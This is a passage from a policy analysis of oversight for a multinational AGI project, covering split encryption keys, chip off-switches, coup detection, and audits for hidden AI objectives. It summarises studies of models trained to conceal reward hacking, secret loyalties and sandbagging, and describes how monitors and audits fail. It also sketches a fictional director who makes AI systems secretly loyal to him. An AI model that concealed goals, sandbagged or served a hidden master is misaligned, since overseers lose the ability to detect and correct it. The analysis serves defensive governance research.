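The voting system fails most clearly at enforcement. Enforcement is a major decision, so punishing the United States for breaking the agreement would require two thirds of the votes, which the other members could not reach without the United States. A rule barring members from voting on their own alleged breaches would help, but the draft has none.

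### Splitting the key to the model

As well as votes, MacAskill wants the project to encrypt its model weights, if it is technically feasible, and distribute the parts among the founding members, so that nobody can decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agree. His reason is that the United States might take full control of the datacentres after creating AGI.

Encryption makes the weights unreadable to anyone without a short secret number, the key. Secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, can split the key among several holders.

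Suppose three governments want to share the key 7 so that any two of them can recover it. They start with a straight line that has height 7 where *x* is zero, such as *y* = 7 + 5*x*. The first government receives the line's height at *x* = 1, which is 12. The second receives the height at *x* = 2, which is 17, and the third receives the height at *x* = 3, which is 22. If the first and third compare their numbers, they can work out that the line rises by 10 over two steps, or 5 per step. They then subtract 5 from 12 to get the height at zero, which is the key, 7. The first government alone knows only that the line has height 12 at *x* = 1. Lines through that point can have any height at zero, so the key could be any number.

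To require shares from six of nine founders, the line is replaced by a curve whose equation includes powers of *x* up to the fifth. It takes six points to determine such a curve. Real systems use very large numbers and work with remainders after division by a large prime, so that five shares reveal nothing about the key.

Four founders can therefore keep a stored model locked by withholding their shares, just as four can block a major decision. The United States can veto any major decision with its 52%, but in the sharing scheme it holds one share like every other founder, so six partners with a copy of the encrypted file could unlock it without American consent. The United States might insist on a second lock that only it can open, which would not weaken the partners' veto.

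Encryption protects a model only while nobody is using it, because computers need the unencrypted weights to run it. Once six founders have agreed to unlock a model for a legitimate purpose, whoever controls the machines running it may be able to keep a full copy. The partners cannot take that copy back by changing their minds. A new model is also unencrypted on the training machines before anyone has split its key, and during an intelligence explosion the newest model could matter most.

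Some chips offer a partial solution. They have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which is supposed to hide code and data even from the machine's owner. If it worked perfectly, the host could run the model without being able to copy it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews this technology along with 19 other ways of controlling AI through hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip already has a protected area. But according to 2025 work that Ansari cites, it could not yet protect a job spread across several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Training a frontier model takes hundreds or thousands of chips. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from SGX, Intel's version for ordinary processors.

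Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to get a powerful model out of a protected system. The host government could have tens of thousands of devices on its territory, along with skilled engineers and plenty of time. Splitting the key makes a stored model harder to steal and lets partners refuse to unlock an old one, but it is much less useful against a host that already runs the model every day.

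### Datacentres abroad

MacAskill also proposes fitting all of the project's datacentres, including the half outside the United States, with off-switches that the leaders of every founding member could use. The draft treaty leaves out the off-switches. It keeps the equal division of computing power but allows the half outside the United States to be in a single founding country.

Partners need no special technology to switch off a datacentre on their own soil, because they can send the police and cut the power. The host would lose up to half of its computing power, which would slow further research and leave it with fewer copies of the AI. The remaining half may still be enough for a coup. Even at the low end of Davidson and colleagues' estimate for 2030, the host would have 500,000 copies after losing half.

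The partners might benefit more from using the foreign half than from being able to switch it off. If they also had a copy of the weights, they could run the same AI for their own defence, and the host would no longer have exclusive access. Six of the eight partners could unlock that copy together. However, the host would probably object to this more strongly than to the off-switch.

MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse foreign off-switches on its own datacentres. As a milder alternative, he suggests that each founding member own a fixed share of the chips and be able to destroy only that share. If the eight partners divided their half equally, each would control about 6% of the total. One partner's mistake would then do limited damage, but no partner could destroy the American half.

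### Chips that need permission

Partners need a way to stop computers on American soil remotely. An off-signal is a poor choice, because the host can block it by disconnecting the cable. Engineers have therefore proposed a chip that stops working unless it keeps receiving permission.

The permission is a licence. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a licence works like a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. When the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or slows down until its operator obtains another licence.

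*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) suggested that some existing chips could support such licences within a year through changes to their firmware, the basic software built into a device. Public documents indicated that the H100 had the necessary security features. But an expert with physical access to the chip might get around a firmware lock by breaking a single component.

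Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed a stronger design, with thousands of small security circuits spread across each new chip. Each circuit controls a simple operation that the chip cannot work without, such as addition or passing data along. It goes through the following steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the circuit has a usage allowance of zero and blocks its operation.
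2. It generates a random number and sends it to the authority that issues licences.
3. If the authority approves, it signs that number with a secret key and sends back the result as a licence.
4. The circuit checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the circuit blocks its operation again.

Each request contains a new random number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

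The design fits the problem well, but the host government would be an unusually dangerous attacker. Petrie mainly had in mind an attack by a secret private project with around a billion dollars, and treated defending against a state with physical access to the chips as more ambitious. States may help design the chips or know about weaknesses in the cryptography. The state that the partners want to restrain might also be home to the chip's designer.

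Partners would therefore want to inspect how manufacturers make the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart perhaps one chip in a thousand, chosen at random. This would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one altered chip if 1,000 had been tampered with, but only a 0.1% chance if one had. So sampling may catch an attempt to disable the off-switch across a whole datacentre, but it will probably miss a single compromised chip, which is enough to leak a model. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that two groups of countries that distrust each other could each supply a security processor. The device would lock if the processors gave different answers.

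Licences could also require several governments' approval. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a special processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that could enforce rules on the AI chip beside it. Aarne and Petrie explain how a group of states might jointly approve these rules by signing each update. In an AGI project, partners could require six of nine signatures for a large training run, or for any use of the chips.

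In April 2026, Ansari found no prototype of a system for multi-party approval of training runs and rated the idea as speculative. Designers had not settled who would manage the keys, what should happen if one signatory did not reply, or how much delay the approvals would add. Ansari rated hardware off-switches slightly higher, as plausible but in need of research. In July, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) still described hardware enforcement as mostly policy proposals rather than designs that engineers could build.

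An estimate Ansari cites for chips that measure their own use gives some idea of the timescale. Developing the chips would take between 18 months and four years, and replacing enough old chips with them would take another four years. A shared project that ordered its own chips could shorten the replacement period, but not the development period.

American politics was further behind than the engineering. In November 2026 Congress was still debating the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters verify where advanced chips are. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that three chip measures were being considered for the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had privately told him they could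 do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Off-switches are more controversial than tracking. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of that name, quotes a clause stating that the bill does not require a kill switch. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that officials would still have to assess whether chips need further mechanisms, which could include a kill switch. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switches and that adding them would be a mistake. This debate is about American control over exported chips, and foreign control over chips in the United States would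 be a much bigger request.

### How many partners should it take to switch off?

MacAskill wants the leaders of all the founding members to have access to the off-switches. He does not say whether one leader could use them alone or whether several would have to agree.

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the eight partners decide independently, and each has a 2% chance per year of ordering a shutdown by mistake and a 50% chance of ordering one during a real seizure of power.

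| Partners needed for a shutdown | Chance of a mistaken shutdown per year | Chance of a shutdown in a real seizure |
|---|---|---|
| One | 15% | 99.6% |
| Two | 1% | 96% |
| Three | 0.04% | 86% |
| Four | 0.001% | 64% |
| All eight | Almost zero | 0.4% |

On these numbers, requiring two partners looks much better than requiring one, because it prevents most of the mistakes and gives up very little protection. Requiring four, as for a block on a major decision, gives up a lot of protection to prevent mistakes that are already rare. If each partner has only a 20% chance of acting in a real seizure, a two-partner switch works about half the time and a four-partner switch about 6% of the time.

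Assuming that the partners' mistakes are independent is too optimistic, as was assuming the same of their willingness to object. A forged intelligence report could convince several governments at once that a coup was under way, and a clever plotter could convince several that nothing was wrong.

A mistaken shutdown could do serious harm if hospitals, power companies and armies had come to depend on the project's AI, because they might all lose it at once. Partners who knew this would hesitate to use the switch even when they should. They would find it easier to order a slowdown than a complete stop. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* argues for chips whose speed an authority can reduce by degrees. With such chips, partners could slow the project while they investigated, and restore full speed if they were wrong.

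A hacker could also misuse the switch. If any one partner can stop the project, a hostile state needs to hack only the least well-defended of eight governments. It might do so during a military crisis, when the United States most needed its AI. If stopping the project required two partners, the hostile state would have to hack two governments.

Licences also create the opposite danger, that someone steals the signing keys and keeps the chips running. Petrie recommends dividing signing authority among several independent parties. If the chips needed six of nine signatures, an American usurper with one key would have to obtain five more. Requiring eight would let any two founders stop the chips, and the usurper would then need seven more keys. A low threshold for stopping the project therefore also makes it harder for the host to forge permission.

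If someone destroyed all the keys, the chips would stop permanently, so Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups in several countries. Petrie also wants each licence to last for days, so that a broken network connection does not stop the chips at once. But a usurper could then keep using the chips for days after the partners stopped signing, which might be long enough to complete a fast seizure of power.

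Requiring every founder's signature would also let the host shut down its partners' chips, even though the rule may seem the safest one for them. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that has secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips. That state could withhold its signature and shut down everyone else's chips while its own kept running. An American usurper could do this to the half of the project outside the United States, leaving only the American half working.

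Under Aarne and Petrie's remedy, every approving state must sign a change to the rules, but a majority can extend the existing rules, which expire after perhaps three months. One state can then block a change, but stopping the project takes enough refusals to deny a majority, which weakens the protection against coups. If the nine founders were the approvers, a usurper in the United States would need four partners to keep signing extensions. More vetoes also slow ordinary decisions.

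### Memorandum 11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, directs national security agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can prevent the use of, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that their people depend on for their missions. The agencies may use contracts "or other means" to do this. The directive is somewhat narrower than press and expert accounts suggested, which described it as banning outside parties from being able to disable the government's AI.

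In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz, fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, connect the memorandum to a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Nguyen sums up the demand on companies as "no kill switches".

An allied government is not a commercial entity, and the United States would not normally call it an adversary, so the clause does not literally forbid an off-switch that belongs to Canada or Japan. Nguyen reads the clause's phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" as applying to disabling a system as well as modifying it. On that reading, a treaty the United States had signed could count as approval.

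A shared project would still have trouble with the memorandum. MacAskill wants private companies to develop the AI, and private companies would also supply the chips. The clause might apply to any of these companies that operated the off-switch or could trigger it. Agencies must also end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Elsewhere, the memorandum requires a supply chain that nobody can sever during a conflict, which makes the policy's purpose clear enough. If an administration won't let American companies switch off a military AI system, it probably won't let partner governments such as Germany's do so either.

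The clause covers only systems that national security staff depend on, so it might not cover research computers. But the same document orders agencies to give those staff broad access to the most advanced models without delay. If the project's newest models went straight into military use, the clause would soon cover the AI that partners most wanted to be able to stop.

A president can replace the memorandum, as this one replaced President Biden's, and a treaty might override it in practice. But the policy shows how far the American position in 2026 was from the one MacAskill's plan needs. The government was also willing to cut off other countries. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) reports that, a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's two most advanced models under export controls that covered every foreign country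 and every foreign citizen in the United States. Anthropic responded by turning the models off worldwide for a time, so allies lost access without having had a vote.

The most likely compromise would exempt military systems. Partners could switch off the project's research computers and commercial services, while American forces kept separate copies of the models on computers that only the US government controlled. The United States might well accept this arrangement. It would leave a president who wanted to seize power with the copies that soldiers and weapons were using, though partners might feel that they had won a real off-switch.

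## Whether partner governments would notice a plot

A veto or an off-switch helps against a seizure of power only if the partners know they need to use it. A head of state may act more or less in public, but a company head or project director depends much more on secrecy.

### What a plotter has to hide

A plotter may need to hide three things, each of which leaves different evidence: their intention, how capable the project's newest models are, and any secret loyalty in the systems the project supplies to others.

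A plot may leave very little evidence while it is still only an intention. Officers who plan a traditional coup have to sound out other officers, any of whom could inform on them. A project director could plan with an AI adviser instead, and the only record might be the logs of those conversations, which the project keeps by default. The logs could also be hard to interpret because, as Davidson and colleagues note, some steps towards a coup look like legal activities such as lobbying, and a pattern might emerge only over many sessions. The intention may also form late, and until it does there is no plot to discover. In one example from Davidson and colleagues, a leader first considers a coup after an AI system points out that seizing power is the best way to achieve the leader's goals.

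Evidence of capability includes test results and the amount of computing power in use. Partners can test any model that the project gives them, but a director could withhold the newest one. Even honest reports could leave partners badly out of date if they came only every four months. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone will bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI takes over AI research completely. Three years of progress is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

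A secret loyalty is different because the plotter has to hand the evidence to other people. Armies and ministries will use the system and can observe how it behaves, but a government that merely buys the system sees nothing else. More evidence lies in the model's weights, its training data, the code the developers used and the record of who changed that code. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to see all of this. They think creating a secret loyalty may require unusual techniques, which would be much easier to spot in the data and code than in the finished model.

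### Why sharing a project makes secrecy harder

Every government that joins the project adds people whom a plotter must recruit or deceive. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 10% if five people know and about 87% if a hundred know. A careful plotter would tell only a few people and deceive the rest, but people outside the plot can still notice inconsistencies in what they are told.

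Foreign officials may also be more willing than the director's own staff to speak up about a plot, because the officials' careers do not depend on the director and their governments would want to know.

Partners in Belfield's joint project could also compare the declared timing, size and data of large training runs with physical evidence. Belfield projects that by 2030 the largest training run could require tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. A datacentre of that size would be very hard to hide.

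Partners could also check whether the chips were busy when they should be idle. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip fails to respond in time, it may be working on an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work, which makes the method easier for a secretive host to accept.

These checks would be good at catching an undeclared training run that used a large share of the project's chips. They would be much less useful against a director who misused a declared run or altered an existing model, which takes far less computing power than training a new one. Even if partners knew exactly when the project trained a disloyal model and how many chips it used, they would still have to find out whether the model was trained on the declared data.

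### When nobody is left to report it

The argument that partners make secrecy harder depends on people reporting a plot, and AI could replace many of those people. Officials who refuse an order also alert others to it. Davidson and colleagues cite the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than comply, and the news was public that night. If an AI system obeyed such an order instead, there would be no resignations for a foreign government to notice.

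If AI does all the research, the number of people who must know about a plot could fall from a hundred to one. Today nobody can secretly build a private army, because it takes too many workers and too much time, but Davidson and colleagues expect that secrecy would be far easier if AI could design and manufacture weapons without human help.

They recommend that separate human teams control different stages of AI development even after AI could do all the work. A shared project could reserve some of those jobs for partners' citizens. They also suggest that developers configure AI systems to alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. Partner governments would be sensible recipients of these alerts, which could partly make up for the loss of human whistleblowers. But a director would ask the systems he or she controlled most closely, and those are the least likely to report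 the request.

Partners would face a similar problem with their own audits. The project's AI would probably be the best auditing tool available, especially if no rival developer remained that could check its work. But Davidson and colleagues warn that a leading project's audits of itself would be unreliable, in part because the AI systems doing the auditing might be secretly loyal too. Partners who borrowed those systems would run the same risk. They could instead use a model that predates any suspected tampering, or one they had built themselves, but it would be weaker than the model it had to examine.

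### Looking for a hidden objective

Researchers study this problem with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden objective and other people try to find out what it is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to get high scores by exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model.

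*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Davidson and colleagues say all four did, but Marks also co-wrote *AuditBench*, so three is probably right. According to Davidson and colleagues, the successful teams had access to the model's training data, while the team that failed could only observe the model from outside. Only one team lacked this access, so we can't be sure that access explains the result. Still, a partner government that only uses the finished product would be in the same position as the team that failed.

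*AuditBench* tests auditing on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model Meta had released openly, with four versions for each of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess.

The investigator was an AI system, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and at the end of each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

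The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which used another AI system to write many varied texts for the model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that examine a model's internal activity were less effective. One of them, which was supposed to make the models more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models often produced false confessions.

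Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Partners would not know in advance which group a model with a real secret loyalty would resemble.

In the behaviour most like loyalty to particular people, which Sheshadri and colleagues call contextual optimism, models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this, and examining the models' internal activity did not help. But with a tool that made the model write as if it were the user, the investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the four versions. The models produced imaginary users who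 worked at Anthropic, which suggested whom to ask about. Partner governments would start with an advantage, because there are only a few people to whom an AGI project's systems could plausibly be secretly loyal. The partners could test how a model behaves when each of those people's interests are at stake.

Partners might do better or worse than this 58% success rate. The investigator had advantages they might lack. It was newer and generally more capable than the models it examined, it had ten guesses, and someone who knew the answer marked them. The researchers had also added each behaviour to a finished model, which may have made it easier to find than a loyalty that developed throughout training. But Haiku 4.5 was a small model, and a stronger investigator with access to the training data might do much better.

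### Finding out what a model can do

The United Kingdom would be a founding member of MacAskill's project, and its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, already does some of the work that a partner's auditors would have to do. Researchers there and at two other organisations tested whether they could detect *sandbagging*, in which a model conceals how capable it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game with five models. Two of them performed below their ability on some tests, and the other three did not. A team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to work out which were which.

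The auditors classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones, because the opposing team had given the honest models harmless quirks that looked suspicious. In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models further, but they classified only two of the five correctly, slightly worse than random guessing would do on average.

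However, the auditors could restore a sandbagging model's full performance every time by training it on one correct answer to a test question. The same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so it did not reliably show which models were. This may not matter much to a partner government that wants to know whether a model is dangerous, because it can measure the model's performance after this training without knowing why the first score was low.

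This method has limits. The tests had clear correct answers, and the auditors took their examples from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model than the ones they were testing. Partners who tested the world's most capable AI on military strategy would often have neither a clear answer nor a stronger model to supply one. The method also wouldn't help with a model that the director had never given the partners.

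False alarms are a serious problem for partners, because they would have to decide whether to accuse an ally's project of treason. Suppose that one in a hundred of the project's models has a secret loyalty. An audit detects 58% of these, the best rate in *AuditBench*, and wrongly flags 10% of the honest models. If the audit flags a model, the chance that it really is disloyal is

(0.01 × 0.58) ÷ (0.01 × 0.58 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.055, or 5.5%.

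If a second audit also flagged the model, and its errors were independent of the first audit's, the probability would rise to 25%. A third such audit would raise it to 66%. Several governments doing separate audits could therefore build a much stronger case than any one of them alone. But if they all used the project's AI to do the auditing, the second and third results would add very little.

### Monitoring in late 2026

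Auditors examine a model before people rely on it, while monitors watch what it does in use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that it is now typical for one frontier AI system to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. Many monitoring techniques are new, and UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that researchers have a poor understanding of their effectiveness and limits.

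In May 2026 UK AISI published a report on how oversight of AI might deteriorate, drawing on interviews with 25 experts. According to its summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, existing techniques largely worked well on the AI systems of the time. But the researchers identified more than twenty ways oversight could become less effective. Because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, some of this loss could go unnoticed. Methods of examining a model's internal activity were not yet mature enough to compensate.

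Taylor, the report's first author, added a personal view that auditors could usually find a hidden goal if the model was aware of having it, but that goals the model was unaware of were usually much harder to catch. This is mildly encouraging for partner governments, because a model could hardly serve someone secretly in many different situations without some awareness of doing so. A simple backdoor, however, might work without any such awareness.

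By December the outlook was worse. AISI had been testing frontier models before their release, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than expected.

A month earlier, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had given a similar warning about models' written reasoning. It studied how well models can solve problems without writing down their reasoning, and how well they can control what they do write. Both are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but together they indicated that written reasoning will become a less useful guide as developers build more intelligent models. If partners sign an agreement that relies on 2026 monitoring methods, those methods may not work on the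 AGI the project eventually builds.

Most of this research is about AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. In a director's plot, the AI would be doing what the director had asked, and the director might also decide what the monitors looked for, so an automated monitor could work perfectly and still raise no alarm. Partners would learn more from the director's instructions to the AI than from the AI's reasoning. Instructions in plain language should stay readable even if models stop writing their reasoning down, but partners would find it difficult to get an accurate copy of them.

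### What a partner would have seen of Dr. Reeves

Suppose several foreign governments had been partners in Project Prometheus, the fictional American project that Dr. Reeves runs, and each had a few researchers working there.

| What happens | What a partner might see | What it could reasonably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Reeves receives very broad powers. | The terms of his appointment | Supervision is weak, but there is no sign of a plot. |
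| AI systems that answer only to Reeves replace the human researchers. | Researchers leaving, including the partner's own | Reeves may want more control, or only faster progress. |
| Reeves consults an AI adviser that nobody else can use. | Unexplained use of computing power | The project may have a model that it has not declared. |
| He orders the AI systems to make all their successors secretly loyal to him. | Nothing, unless it can read his instructions or the training records | With those records, it would have clear proof. |
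| Outside organisations test the new systems. | Good test results | The systems appear safe. |
| The US military deploys the systems. | Contracts and deliveries | The military depends heavily on one supplier. |
| Robots surround the White House. | The coup itself | Reeves is seizing power. |

The researchers' departure is the best warning a partner could see without special access, but it comes before Reeves has decided to do anything illegal. He starts to fear the Pentagon only later, so anyone investigating his motives when the researchers left would correctly conclude that he wasn't planning anything illegal. Once he gives the order, proof exists, but only in records he controls. The partners next see good test results, which would make them less suspicious just as the danger increased.

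Partners who waited for evidence of a plot would therefore probably have missed this one. They would have done better to agree in advance that certain visible conditions required an explanation whatever the director's motives, such as the number of human researchers falling below a minimum or one person having sole use of a model. Such a rule would cause many false alarms, since any project under pressure to move quickly has ordinary reasons to automate its research. But it would have given the partners grounds to question Reeves while the project still had staff who could answer.

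## What access partner governments would need inside the project

The only proof of Dr. Reeves's plot was in records he controlled. Whether partner governments could have found it depends on what the project was required to show them and whether they had people inside it who knew where to look.

### Briefings, board seats and resident staff

In the lightest form of access, managers use briefings and published reports to tell partners how capable the models are, who uses them and for what. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share this information even about models that never leave the project, because those models may do the research that produces the next generation. But they treat allied countries as outsiders to inform "where possible", after the project's own staff, the host's executive and legislature, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes.

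Briefings mainly make partners more likely to object to a seizure of power, because a government that knows how fast the project is moving has more reason to fear being shut out of it. They do much less to help partners notice a plot, since the plotter may be giving the briefing. Davidson and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to have enough access to check that the reports are accurate and that the project has left out only what it must. Briefings also give partners no authority over the project.

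A board seat with a right to documents gives a partner some of that authority. Governors could ask for the list of people allowed to use each model, the computing budget or the contracts with the armed forces. This supports the premise that nobody has sole control, at least for decisions that reach the board. But the right covers only documents that exist, and the people under scrutiny write most of them. A governor who has never heard of a secret model can't ask for its test results. Boards also tend to meet every few weeks or months, which may be too slow.

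Resident technical staff would work inside the project, with accounts on its internal models and the right to read training records and computing logs. They would have by far the best chance of noticing a plot like Reeves's. They could also raise the alarm the same day, which makes it more plausible that partners could act in time.

Even resident staff cannot make their home government object. Some may adopt the views of the managers they work with. A few dozen people also cannot read everything a million AI systems produce, so they would need their own AI and enough computing power to run it.

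None of this access stops the host from expelling its partners. Resident staff may be the easiest to remove, because they depend on the host for visas, security clearances and building passes.

### Which AI capabilities partners could use

Partners might also want to use the project's AI themselves. Davidson and colleagues recommend different rules for four kinds of capability that could help someone seize power.

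| Capability | Who should have it | What a partner government might get |
|---|---|---|
| Military research and weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them | Probably nothing. The detailed advice mentions only the host's own executive and legislature. |
| Hacking and cyber defence | First the people who secure critical systems, then a wider group | Early help in securing its own systems, if it counts as one of the project's overseers |
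| AI research | Employees in several teams, auditors and AI safety institutes | Access for its technical staff, if they work as auditors |
| Strategy and persuasion | The public, or else a range of trusted groups that includes foreign governments | The same access as the head of state and the project's executives |

Keeping weapons research from partner governments is a sensible way to protect against theft, but it leaves them least able to counter a head of state who uses the project to arm the military.

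Equal access to strategic advice would still be valuable, because partners could ask the AI how somebody might use the project to seize power and how to prevent it. Davidson and colleagues add that if trusted groups cannot use a powerful capability, they should at least be able to monitor its use, with access to saved logs and transcripts. Under that rule, Reeves could not have had an adviser whose conversations nobody else could read.

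Access to AI research matters most for catching secret loyalties. Davidson and colleagues warn that auditors may fail if the project's AI does far more research on hiding a loyalty than the auditors can do on finding one. So they want no single team to have much better models or much more computing power than everyone else. Even with access to the project's best model, a partner's auditors could miss a secret loyalty if they could run only a hundred copies of the model while the director could run a million.

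### What Britain's testers could see

The UK's AI Security Institute is the closest real example of a partner government's technical staff. The leading AI companies let it test their models before release, but only voluntarily (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

The AI Security Institute has sometimes had much more access than a customer would. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development. In May 2026 the institute tested a new version of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills that the company had not released to the public. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the model completed a simulated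 attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed. The institute runs such tests with some safety filters disabled and with access to the open internet.

That access is good for finding out what a model can do. However, these accounts describe access to models that companies chose to hand over, not to training records or logs of who was using which model inside the company. The institute could have measured the abilities of Reeves's systems, but it would not have seen the order that made them loyal to him.

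Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the UK institute first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the institute had not tested an Anthropic model before release. Comparable American organisations did get access, according to the Financial Times. The institute's access also varied by company, since it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a week earlier. The European Union's cybersecurity agency received the older Mythos 5 that month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

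Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. According to Stan, an official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interprets it as a sign of a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety.

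Britain is one of America's closest allies, and Bloomberg calls the institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Yet the institute lost some of its access after what most reports describe as a request, and a minister had to lobby to get it back. A partner with treaty rights would be in a stronger position, but America would probably still want to see new models first.

### The export order of June 2026

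In June, the export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models had already cut allies off more completely. A 12 June letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, required a licence to export Mythos or Fable "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied even to the company's foreign employees.

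Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organisation not incorporated in the United States, so the term excludes foreign citizens with permanent residence. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Yet the order applied to foreigners from every country.

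It therefore covered the British institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the European Union, which had just spent weeks negotiating for Mythos. The EU received an offer of access in early June and lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

An order like this could also apply to resident staff. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as an export to that person's home country. A Japanese engineer on a two-year posting to an American AGI project could therefore lose access while still working there.

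Lawyers doubted that the order was legal. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely is not an export. But this objection would be little help to resident staff, because it relies on customers sending prompts and getting answers without ever receiving the model itself. According to Harvard Law Review, direct access to a model's weights probably does count as a release of technology. The host therefore has stronger legal grounds for ending a partner's access when that access is deeper.

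The order's scope was unusual, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes it as probably an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the department has used fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and disabled both models for everyone that day because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. A customer with staff in Canada sued eleven days later. A host can therefore end its allies' access by an ordinary administrative act, and the courts may take much longer to respond.

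On 26 June Lutnick lifted the restriction on Mythos 5 for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic said the approved organisations were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. A Canadian employee of one of these organisations could therefore presumably use the model again before the Canadian government could.

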